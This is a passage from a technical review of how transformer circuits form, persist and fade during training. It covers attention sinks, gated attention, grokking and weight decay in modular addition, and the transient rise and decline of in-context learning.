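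The contrast between the tests may arise because Sok and colleagues chose heads by measuring attention to the first token on MMLU questions, which selected heads that were dormant on MMLU. Guo and colleagues had already found a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant on some texts and active on others. On Wikipedia articles, head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to the first token, and zeroing it makes little difference. On computer code from GitHub, it attends to other tokens, and zeroing it clearly worsens the predictions. Many other heads in the model also change with the context, though the conditions are harder to describe for most of them.

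If some of the pruned heads become active during multi-step arithmetic, that would explain the drop on GSM8K. But the drop could also come from small errors, which can build up over a long written solution but have little chance to in a multiple-choice answer. Repeating the pruning with heads chosen by their attention on GSM8K would help separate these explanations.

### Removing the token instead of the heads

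Removing the sink token can do much more harm than removing a sink head. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared models trained with and without a fixed start marker. If a model had always seen the marker in training, removing it afterwards eliminated the sink and made the model perform much worse. Models trained without a marker formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first.

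Both results make sense because removing a sink head deletes an output that was already small, while removing the sink token leaves the head in place and forces its attention onto other tokens. In the eight-word example, each of the seven ordinary words received 1% of the attention. Without the first word, and with their scores unchanged, each would receive 14.3%, so their combined contribution would be about 14 times as large. This can happen in most of the model's heads at once, and every later layer receives the extra output.

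Experiments by Gu and colleagues point to the same conclusion. Models that had learned to use an extra sink position performed significantly worse without it, even though the first token was still available. Part of this drop could have a simpler cause, because input without a start marker is unfamiliar to a model that has always seen one.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that sinks help by preventing over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and too much blending would make those positions hard to tell apart. This explanation is compatible with the idea that sinks let heads do nothing, but it describes the benefit for the model as a whole.

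Researchers also do not fully agree on whether the sink carries information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites a recent analysis according to which the sink carries global information that shapes the model's output. If that holds for ordinary language models too, removing the sink token would also delete information that later positions use.

### Models without the constraint

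If sinks exist because attention weights must add up to one, they should disappear when that requirement is removed. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. In their small models, the share of sink heads fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, the share was 30%. The requirement that weights add up to one therefore matters more than the exponential function in softmax.

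In billion-parameter models, switching to sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Guo and colleagues got a similar result on their copying task with ReLU attention, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. The model solved the task within 200 steps and formed no sink.

Another approach keeps softmax but adds a way to turn down a head's output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position. A gate of 0.02 makes the output 50 times smaller, no matter where the head attends. They tested gates in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters, some trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Gating reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% on average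 across layers, and from 83% to 4% in one layer.

Performance also improved, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, falling from 6.03 to 5.76 in the larger model. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between W_V and W_O, so the improvement isn't evidence that sinks are harmful.

Sagitova and colleagues derived the best possible rule for their simplified model, in which surplus heads add noise. Their rule, Bayes-softmax, divides a head's exponentiated scores by the average total over all heads instead of by the head's own total, so a head with low scores everywhere gets little weight. This result concerns prediction error, not sinks, but it is consistent with the gains from gating.

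The gates that Qiu and colleagues measured were mostly close to zero, so heads in these models still contribute little at many positions, but they no longer need the first token to do so. Sok and colleagues point out that their pruning method would fail in a model with an explicit outlet for surplus attention, and that nobody has tested whether the redundant heads disappear from such models or use the outlet. Researchers would have to examine the gates to find inactive heads in a gated model, because a head with a closed gate can have any attention pattern.

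## Does training erase a memorised solution once a general one exists?

When a component stops being useful, training could leave its weights alone or remove them. Removal is easiest to study in grokking, where a small model first memorises its training examples and much later learns a general rule that makes the memorised answers unnecessary. For one such task, researchers know the general rule in enough detail to estimate how much the model relies on memorisation and how much on the rule at every checkpoint.

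### Adding numbers by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the one-layer transformer mentioned earlier, which learns to add modulo 113. The model has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on the whole training set at every step with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly with each update.

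The model treats each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, the embedding turns a number a into the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of the two numbers to get the angle of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights compare this angle with every possible answer c. The logit of c is roughly proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

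A single frequency may barely separate the correct answer from a wrong one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so when the two waves are added, it totals 0.008 and the correct answer totals 2. The model used five frequencies, and models from other training runs used different ones.

The formula requires the model to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, and two of the heads do part of this multiplication. At the equals sign, a head's attention to the first number follows a wave that depends on both numbers, so it can be close to 0 for one pair and close to 1 for another. The values the head copies also follow a wave, and weighting them by the attention produces the products in the formula.

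The other two heads have opposite attention patterns but copy nearly the same thing. If one puts 80% of its weight on the first number, the other puts about 20% there. Their patterns vary with the input, but the variation cancels out, so together they always add both numbers at full strength. Nanda and colleagues speculate that these heads amplify the embeddings, which weight decay keeps small.

### Measuring two solutions in one model

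A researcher who knows the five frequencies can remove one solution and test the other. Restricted loss is the model's loss when its logits keep only the parts that the rotation algorithm produces at those frequencies, so it measures how well the general solution works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits keep everything except those frequencies. A memorised table should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects a model that relies on memorisation but makes one that relies on rotation fail.

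Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The training loss stayed low throughout circuit formation, even though the model was shifting from one solution to the other. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during that phase and sharply during cleanup. In four more runs with different random seeds, memorisation also ended at around step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

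Both measures depend on knowing the finished mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from that mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. So if the model had used a sixth frequency and later stopped using it, excluded loss would count that frequency as part of the memorised solution.

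At the end of training, little of the memorised solution remained in the model's output. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the logits lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the removed part had been slightly harmful. These tests cover only the model's output, so they do not show whether someone could still recover the old answers from its weights. The embedding retained a sixth frequency that later parts of the model barely used, much like the extra circles that Zhong and colleagues found.

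### Why accuracy on new pairs jumps so late

If the general solution starts to form by step 1,400, why does the model still fail on new pairs 8,000 steps later? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a simulation that helps explain the delay. It represents the memorised and general solutions as lookup tables whose strengths can change. Both tables give the correct answer on training pairs. On new pairs, the general table is still correct, but the memorised table confidently gives a wrong answer.

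Suppose the two strengths always add up to a logit of 10, and the other answers have logits of zero. With 113 possible answers, the probability of the correct one is:

| General strength | Memorised strength | Training pair | New pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 99.5% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 7 | 99.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.5% | 36% |
| 7 | 3 | 99.5% | 89% |
| 10 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Performance on the training pairs does not show the shift from the memorised solution to the general one. On a new pair, the model's answer switches from wrong to right when the general solution becomes stronger than the memorised one. This happens at around the same time for many pairs, so accuracy on new pairs rises abruptly even though the strengths of the two solutions change gradually.

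In this illustration, the loss on new pairs falls from the beginning, but in the real transformer it stayed flat until cleanup. The main idea still holds, because Nanda and colleagues found that restricting intermediate checkpoints to the five frequencies improved accuracy before the full model had generalised. The general solution was already working, but the rest of the model's output obscured it.

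### Why weight decay favours one solution

Varma and colleagues explain the replacement by comparing how efficiently the two circuits use their weights. Even after a model answers every training pair correctly, it can lower its loss by raising the correct logits, but this normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The model can therefore reduce its total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

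Grokking occurs only if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one and takes longer to learn. In the simulation, a less efficient general circuit never grew. When the model learned both circuits at the same speed, it did well on new pairs from the start. Varma and colleagues say it is an open question why general circuits are slower to learn.

Efficiency doesn't always imply complete removal. Suppose the model needs a logit of 10, and the memorised circuit needs twice the norm of the general one to produce a logit of 1. If each circuit's norm grows in proportion to its logit and the circuits share no weights, the decay penalty is proportional to

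G² + 4M²

where G and M are the logits they supply. The penalty is 400 if the memorised circuit supplies everything and 100 if the general one does. But it is only 80 if the general circuit supplies 8 and the memorised circuit 2, so the cheapest solution keeps part of the memorised circuit.

This calculation changes with depth. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ, so the norm grows as the κ-th root of the logit. With four layers, the penalty is proportional to √G + 4√M. This gives 12.6 for the memorised circuit alone, 8.5 for the same mixture and 3.2 for the general circuit alone, so dropping the memorised circuit entirely gives the lowest penalty. Varma and colleagues show that both outcomes can occur in their simplified model, depending on κ. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit but does not by itself guarantee that training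 erases the memorised one.

### Changing the size of the dataset

A memorised solution has to store every additional training pair, whereas a general rule covers new pairs without storing anything more. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. They tested this prediction on one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113.

To measure the norm that memorising requires, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. To measure the norm that the general solution requires, they trained networks on large datasets and kept only the networks in which rotation accounted for over 95% of the logits. The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed constant in the others. Efficiency varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient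 than some general ones.

The theory also predicted that a model could lose a general solution. Varma and colleagues trained models on all the pairs until the models answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. They call this ungrokking. The threshold in subset size was sharp, and it was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried.

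Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency explanation because few other accounts would have predicted it. The subset contained no new or contradictory examples that could have overwritten the rule, and the rule still gave the correct answer for every pair in it. The result also shows that training weakens the general solution when memorising is more efficient, so training doesn't favour a solution merely because it is general.

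The experiment could also help show whether the first memorised solution was gone. If part of it survived in the weights, a model that had memorised certain pairs before grokking should memorise them again faster than a model that had never memorised them.

With a dataset close to the critical size, the memorising and general circuits should be about equally efficient. Under the theory, the model can then end up with a mixture of the two, but it doesn't have to. Varma and colleagues trained 200 models on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with clearly intermediate accuracy on new pairs, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of steps before generalising fully. These results suggest that a memorised solution can persist for a long time alongside a general one when neither is clearly more efficient.

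An observation by Nanda and colleagues seems to contradict the prediction that the critical size doesn't depend on weight decay. Their models never learned to add modulo 53 with a decay of 1, but they did with a decay of 5. They suggest that the smaller table is so easy to memorise that the general solution only becomes preferable with stronger decay. Another explanation, consistent with Varma and colleagues' theory, is that the weaker decay would also have worked, but too slowly for the length of the run. Training the models with a decay of 1 for longer could show which explanation is right.

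### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because some models grok without it. Results vary with the model and the training method.

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation. Excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the general circuit never formed. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, produced grokking in some runs without weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

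More recent studies also found that models failed to generalise without weight decay. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five models trained to add modulo 31 generalised within 15,000 epochs without weight decay, while every run with a nonzero decay of up to 0.003 did. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), models trained on several tasks together took around 98,000 steps to grok two tasks with a weight decay of 0.1 and did not grok without it.

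A model that fails to grok within a fixed number of steps might still grok later, and some models do grok without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a model with 12,000 parameters to add modulo 10, using ten random seeds per setting. Two of the ten runs grokked without weight decay, nine grokked at a decay of 0.1, and none grokked at 1.0, where the decay was too strong for the model to learn. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay in a simplified model.

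Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this tendency. This would explain why grokking is slower with less weight decay but can still happen with none. The extension is reasonable, although they offer it as speculation.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a theory based on shrinking weights. A network without attention, trained without weight decay, grokked while the norm of its weights kept rising, and much later it stopped generalising. With a small weight decay of 0.01, the norm fell or levelled off and test accuracy stayed at its peak. The study tracked statistics of each layer's weights, which cannot show whether an old memorised solution had returned or the network had learned a new one.

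These results suggest that a general solution can take over while the memorised one remains. In the lookup-table example, suppose the memorised strength stays at 10 while the general strength grows from 0 to 20. The model then answers new pairs correctly, as it would if the memorised strength had fallen to zero, but the old table is still there. Good accuracy after grokking is therefore not evidence that training removed the memorised solution, and it would be a mistake to assume that it did in a model without weight decay.

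### How fast an unused weight fades

Some changes to a model's weights have no effect on its training predictions, so the loss gives no gradient along them. Weight decay is then the only thing that changes the weights in those directions. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has just two weights:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and the weights start at −1 and 1. The example affects both weights equally, so training first moves them to about 0 and 2. This gives the correct answer for 1 + 1, but the model also predicts that 3 + 1 is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example, and the smallest are 1 and 1. Weight decay slowly moves the weights towards these values, so the model learns to add.

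The mistake comes from the difference d between the weights. As long as they add up to 2, the prediction for 3 + 1 is 4 − d. The loss doesn't affect d, so with learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies d by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the fraction left is approximately

exp(−ηλT)

When d has fallen from 2 to 0.1, the model predicts 3.9. The difference approaches zero but never quite reaches it.

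In the modular addition model, the learning rate η was 0.001 and the weight decay λ was 1, so a weight with no gradient would shrink to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. It would shrink to 0.03% during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation and to 1% during the 4,600 steps of cleanup. Since the memorised solution was still masking the general one at the end of circuit formation, most of its weights must have had gradients that kept them from fading. These weights presumably still lowered the training loss until the general circuit was strong enough to do so without them.

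*Grokking Can Be Steered* measured the part of a model's weights that doesn't affect its training predictions. Without weight decay, the norm of this part rose slightly, from 36.0 at epoch 300 to 37.3 at epoch 750. At epoch 300, the norm was lower in every run that later grokked than in any run without weight decay. But when the comparison included other learning rules, no single threshold separated the models that later grokked from those that didn't, so the norm early in training doesn't predict grokking alone.

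The fading time also depends on the optimiser. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived it for linear models trained with momentum, where each update includes a fraction β of the previous one. The weights along a direction with no gradient then take about (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps to fall to 37% of their initial size. With β = 0.9 and the values above, that is 100 steps instead of 1,000. AdamW applies weight decay separately from momentum, so the simpler formula, 1/(ηλ), holds there.

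Comparing values of λ without accounting for the learning rate can therefore be misleading. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best weight decay was 0.001 for an MLP trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW, a 5,000-fold difference. But the MLP's learning rate was 30 times as high, so weight decay shrank the transformer's weights only about 170 times as fast per step, assuming SGD had no momentum.

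The same study's results roughly match the formula. At a decay of 0.001, the MLP generalised on average about 25,000 steps after it had fitted the training data, and the formula gives a fading time of 33,000 steps. At 0.0001, the average delay was about 220,000 steps, and the formula gives 333,000. With only three runs per setting, the match could be partly luck, but the delay grew almost in proportion to the fading time, as it should if the MLP can't generalise until unused weights shrink.

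### The same calculation for a language model

Language models normally use much lower learning rates and weaker weight decay than grokking experiments do. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained the 1B model for 143,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, which fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. The average rate was therefore 55% of the peak, and the rates for all the steps add up to

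143,000 × 0.0003 × 0.55 ≈ 23.6

With weight decay λ, the fraction of an unused weight that remains is exp(−23.6λ). Assuming a weight decay of 0.01 for Pythia, 79% remains. The second row of the table uses the same schedule with a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting in other language models.

| Weight decay | Unused from the start | Unused from halfway | Product of two weights unused from the start |
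| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 79% | 95% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 57% | 0.9% |

The last column matters for attention heads because a head's copying depends on the product of W_V and W_O, and its attention scores depend on the product of W_Q and W_K. If a head lost its function at the start of training and its weights had no gradient, a weight decay of 0.01 would reduce its copying to 62% of its original strength. Other weights in the model might also change what the head receives and how later layers use its output, but weight decay alone would not come close to erasing the head.

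The modular addition experiment ran for 40,000 steps, so the corresponding sum was 40, which is multiplied by a weight decay of 1. For Pythia, the sum is 23.6 and the weight decay is 0.01. An unused weight in the small model was therefore exposed to about 170 times as much decay, so the cleanup seen there is weak evidence that the same cleanup happens in language models.

This calculation ignores a short warmup, in which the learning rate rises to its peak. Including it would hardly change the result, but two other assumptions matter more.

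The formula holds only if the optimiser applies weight decay directly to the weights, as AdamW does. In the older method, decay is added to the gradient, so Adam rescales it too. If a weight had no other gradient, Adam would move it towards zero by about the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of λ. At Pythia's peak learning rate, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 70 steps.

The other assumption, a gradient of exactly zero, is unlikely to hold in a real language model. Even a head that contributes almost nothing will receive small gradients that vary from batch to batch, and Adam can turn them into steps of ordinary size. If every step were as large as the learning rate and its direction were random, a weight would typically drift by about 0.07 over Pythia's training. Matrices of this size usually start with entries of about 0.02, so random drift could overwrite an unused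 weight long before decay removed it. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes nothing pulls the weight back, but it means a head whose weights are still large at the end of training may have lost its old function.

### A model that becomes simpler late in training

Models can become simpler after learning to perform well on tasks other than modular addition. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence has its own hidden rule for calculating a number y from a list of four numbers x, with some noise added. The model sees several examples and must predict y for the next x.

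Over the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict roughly zero every time, which is the best guess without looking at the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, its estimated complexity, measured by the LLC, fell substantially while its predictions for typical sequences kept improving.

The normalisation step before the final output multiplies each dimension of the residual stream by a learned weight, and many of these weights went to zero over this period. The unembedding weights collapsed in a similar way, so the model's predictions came to depend on only a few dimensions. The collapse later spread to earlier normalisation layers, especially the one before the first attention layer.

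The embeddings began to lose a dimension shortly before step 40,000, as the model started to represent x and y in the same four dimensions instead of using a separate fifth one for y. The weakest dimension accounted for about 3% of the variation in the embedded inputs at step 1,000 and about half that by the end of training.

Some attention heads also stopped responding to the content of the input and settled on fixed positions, such as the current token, the previous token, or earlier x or y tokens. Their attention became sharper, with lower entropy, so this kind of simplification differs from a return to uniform attention. A head with such a pattern can still be useful, but it no longer has to compare tokens to determine where to attend.

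These collapses could explain why the LLC fell. If one matrix stops using an output dimension and feeds a second matrix with 64 outputs, the 64 weights that multiply that dimension no longer matter, which would lower the LLC by 32. In the real model, the unused dimensions don't vanish completely and normalisation comes between the matrices, so the effect is harder to calculate. Hoogland and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture. A fall in complexity also doesn't imply that weight decay caused it, since the list-sorting model of Urdshals and Urdshals became simpler without weight decay.

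From step 40,000 onwards, as the regression model became simpler, it also got worse at learning from examples when the values of x were much larger than usual. Such inputs were extremely rare in training, so this ability did little to lower the average loss, which continued to improve as the ability weakened. Cleanup in modular addition removed memorised answers that the model no longer needed and that made it wrong on new pairs, whereas here training weakened an ability that still worked.

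## Can a solution that still works be crowded out, and do its parts survive?

The regression model lost an ability that its training data rarely required, but transformers can also lose one that gives the right answer on every training example. In the best-studied case, a model stops using information in the prompt (in-context learning) and instead recalls information it stored in its weights during training (in-weights learning).

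### Two ways to label a character

Suppose a model sees eight handwritten characters, each followed by a number as its label, and must give the label of a ninth. Throughout training, character X has the label 23 and Y has 24. In a typical sequence, X and Y each appear three times with their labels, two other labelled characters appear once each, and the model must then label another X. The model can copy the label from an earlier X in the sequence, or it can recall from training that X is 23. Both strategies give 23, so researchers have to change the sequence to tell which one the model uses.

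| Prompt | In-context answer for X | In-weights answer for X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 23 | 23 |
| New labels: X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Swapped labels: X 24, Y 23 | 24 | 23 |
| No earlier X | A guess | 23 |

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on this task for up to 50 million steps, using 1,600 characters and 20 drawings of each. Accuracy on prompts with new labels rose, peaked and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. Accuracy on prompts with no earlier X rose slowly over the same period. In-context learning had looked permanent in earlier work with the same settings because training had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

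The models had plenty of opportunity to memorise the drawings' labels, because there were only 32,000 drawings and the models had to label each one about 50,000 times in a full run. They were not memorising whole sequences. A full run used 1.6 billion of about 10²⁷ possible sequences, so repeats were very rare.

In-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly when there were more characters. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because each character then appears less often. Their explanation fits the bigram gradient, which is smaller for rarer tokens. Adding layers had no consistent effect.

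### Weight decay can preserve the ability

In-context learning declined in these models without any weight decay, so weight decay erasing an unused circuit can't explain the decline. When Singh and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights, in-context learning declined more slowly. At some strengths it did not decline at all during the run, and in-weights learning rose and fell instead. They conclude that in-context learning can be done with smaller weights than in-weights learning. Varma and colleagues made the same kind of efficiency argument about grokking.

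Penalties above 0.0001 brought the decline back, but in-weights accuracy stayed near zero. These penalties seem to have been too strong for the models to learn properly, so this decline probably had a different cause.

In-context learning lasted longer when the penalty covered the MLPs or the network that encodes the drawings, but it still declined when the penalty covered only the attention layers. This fits earlier evidence that MLPs store memorised information, and suggests that in-context learning fades because memorisation competes with it.

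Wider models also kept in-context learning for longer. When Singh and colleagues trained models on data that only one of the strategies could solve, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. They infer that a wider residual stream reduces competition between the two strategies rather than directly strengthening in-context learning.

### What replaces in-context learning

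*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the decline in a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, in order to examine the model's internals. Each sequence had two labelled characters followed by the one to be labelled, drawn from a set of 12,800 characters.

The winning strategy was a hybrid called context-constrained in-weights learning. Given the prompt "A 23, B 1, X", the final model answers 23, even though 23 follows A in the prompt. It recalls from training that 23 is the label for X, but it can only choose a label that appears in the prompt. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, accuracy was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels.

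The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. On prompts with swapped labels, the model at first mostly followed the prompt and later followed its memory.

### Which parts survive the switch

Most of the change was in what the first-layer heads attended to.

| Heads | During in-context learning | After the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, at each label | Attend to the character before the label | Attend to the label itself |
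| Layer 2, at the character to be labelled | Attend to the label after a matching character and copy it | Attend to the label that training paired with the character and copy it |

The second-layer heads can do both jobs with nearly the same weights. At first, the two layers form an ordinary induction circuit. In the prompt X 23, Y 24, X, the first layer marks the position of 23 as preceded by X. After the switch, the first layer produces a similar signal from the label 23 alone, because the model has learned that 23 goes with X. The second layer can therefore still find its match even if the character before 23 is Y. Singh and colleagues believe the hybrid works this way, but they could not directly verify what the first-layer heads write.

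They tested the division of labour by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they gave every checkpoint the final version of layer 2 and the unembedding, in-context learning still rose and fell at the usual times, except at the very start of training. When they froze the embeddings and layer 1 at one checkpoint, the model's behaviour hardly changed after that point, even though the rest of the weights came from later checkpoints. Because the embeddings and layer 1 were frozen together, this experiment can't separate the role of the embeddings from that of the layer 1 heads, though the attention patterns suggest that the heads matter.

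The first-layer heads are therefore repurposed as a group. At the end of training, the model scored 98.7% on a test of the hybrid strategy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell to 57.5% when Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to the values. These ablations covered all eight first-layer heads together, so an idle head could have gone unnoticed.

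The second-layer heads still find a label and copy it. The first layer stops attending to the previous token, so the model can no longer learn a new pairing from the prompt. A behavioural test would show that in-context learning was gone, but the model would still be using half of the circuit behind it.

That half also remained usable for in-context learning. Singh and colleagues took layer 2 and the unembedding from the end of training, kept them fixed, and trained the rest of a new model on data that only in-context learning can solve. The new model learned quickly, while a model trained entirely from scratch got stuck on a long plateau.

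However, surviving parts can become too specialised. In a run on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy, the second layer could support in-context learning if it was taken from a checkpoint between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences, but not from an earlier or later one. Later checkpoints of this run never developed in-context learning after being switched to the ordinary data.

These experiments don't show whether the first layer's old function has been erased. Retraining the final model on data that requires in-context learning would help settle this.

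The random seed affected when the decline happened but not its overall shape. Changes to the architecture mattered more. The two-layer attention-only model developed in-context learning only with learned positional embeddings. In one setting with MLPs, in-context learning disappeared and then came back, so Singh and colleagues limited their main analysis to models without MLPs.

### Why the losing strategy appears first

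The plateau is surprising because in-context learning appeared quickly on data that the hybrid could also solve. One explanation is that while the model is slowly learning the hybrid, it builds a second layer that in-context learning can also use. The hybrid doesn't need similar help from in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never emerged, but the hybrid developed almost as usual.

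They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", and describe it with a small mathematical model. Vectors b and c represent the shared second layer, a represents the first layer's role in in-context learning, and d represents its role in the hybrid. Stars mark the correct values, ⊗ is the product that combines vectors into one table, and the loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

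The first bracket is the error of in-context learning plus a handicap μ, and the factor after it is the error of the hybrid. Because the two are multiplied, progress on either strategy lowers the loss. The last term penalises the model for using a and d together.

To see how this produces a rise and fall, replace each vector with a single number whose correct value is 1. Suppose that b and c are already correct and that μ and α are both 0.1. Then

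L = ((1 − a)² + 0.1)(1 − d)² + 0.1a²d²

If the model has learned only in-context learning (a = 1, d = 0), the loss is 0.1. Raising d to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.082, so the model starts to learn the hybrid. As d grows, the last term means that reducing a also lowers the loss. Gradient descent ends at a = 0 and d = 1, where the loss is zero, and the loss never has to rise along the way.

In-context learning leads at first because it is faster to learn. In the simulations, the vector d had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, which slowed the hybrid down. In-context learning rose and then fell in most of the 12 runs, while some runs stayed on the initial plateau. The model doesn't explain why the hybrid wins, since the researchers chose the vector sizes that slowed it down.

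They suspect that the handicap comes from comparing different drawings. In-context learning has to match the new X to another drawing of X, which changes from prompt to prompt, while the hybrid matches it to a label that never changes. To test this, they made the matching drawing in the prompt identical to the new one. In-context learning then persisted, as the mathematical model predicts when μ is zero. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model with MLPs, although in-context learning declines slowly in models of that size and had not finished declining in the ordinary run either.

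*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) supports the same general rule. It predicts that in-context learning will fade if it ends up less accurate than in-weights learning. In the paper's artificial task, in-context learning did not fade even after millions of training steps. On handwritten characters, where only half the examples in a prompt were relevant, it partly faded.

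### Trading loss against complexity

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation of why a model learns one solution and then replaces it with another. In the paper, a two-layer transformer has to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in the prompt. Training uses a fixed set of M rules, so the model can either memorise them or learn a method that works for any rule.

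Suppose each task has a single slope, which is always 1 or 3 in training. The noise has a variance of 0.125, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 2.4. The best predictor for the training data weighs only those two slopes and estimates 3.0, because 3 fits the example much better than 1. Ridge regression, the general method, estimates 2.4/1.125, or about 2.1. Ridge is less accurate on the training slopes but much more accurate if the true slope is new, such as 2.2.

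With 16 to 128 training rules, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising predictor, so their loss on new rules fell and then rose. With very few rules, they went straight to memorising. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics. Given n data points, each solution has an approximate cost of

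n × loss + LLC × ln n

and the solution with the lower cost is preferred. The LLC is the complexity measure introduced earlier. Since n grows faster than ln n, a simple solution can win at first and lose later. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises the LLC by 10, it becomes preferable at about n = 9,100. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001, the change comes at about n = 117,000. A larger set of rules makes ridge regression nearly as accurate as memorising, so models should stay with it for longer.

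The measurements partly support this. The gap in loss shrank as the number of rules grew, and the estimated LLC of the memorising models rose above that of ridge regression around the point where the temporary ridge phase began to appear. But the LLC unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, perhaps because the trained models only approximated the memorising predictor.

The formula describes Bayesian inference, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to gradient descent by analogy, with training time in place of n. The formula also predicts that every model will eventually leave ridge regression if the number of rules is finite. The models with 362 or more rules did not, and Carroll and colleagues leave open whether they would have with longer training.

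This account is compatible with competition for shared parts. In the mathematical model of Singh and colleagues, the handicap μ acts as a difference in loss, and the longer vector d acts as extra complexity. The trade-off explains how the number of rules affects the outcome, but by itself it doesn't explain why in-context learning emerges more slowly when it is the only strategy that works. Shared parts do explain that. Carroll and colleagues studied the models' predictions and did not trace individual heads, so their results don't show which parts survived.

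*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) suggests that a general solution can appear and then disappear without competition between circuits. It analyses kernel machines, which have no attention heads, on the same kind of regression task. A kernel machine combines a fixed set of functions and cannot develop new internal features. As the amount of training data grows, the machine first learns the average of the training rules, then terms up to the third degree that together approximate ridge regression, and finally higher-degree terms that pull its predictions towards the memorised rules.

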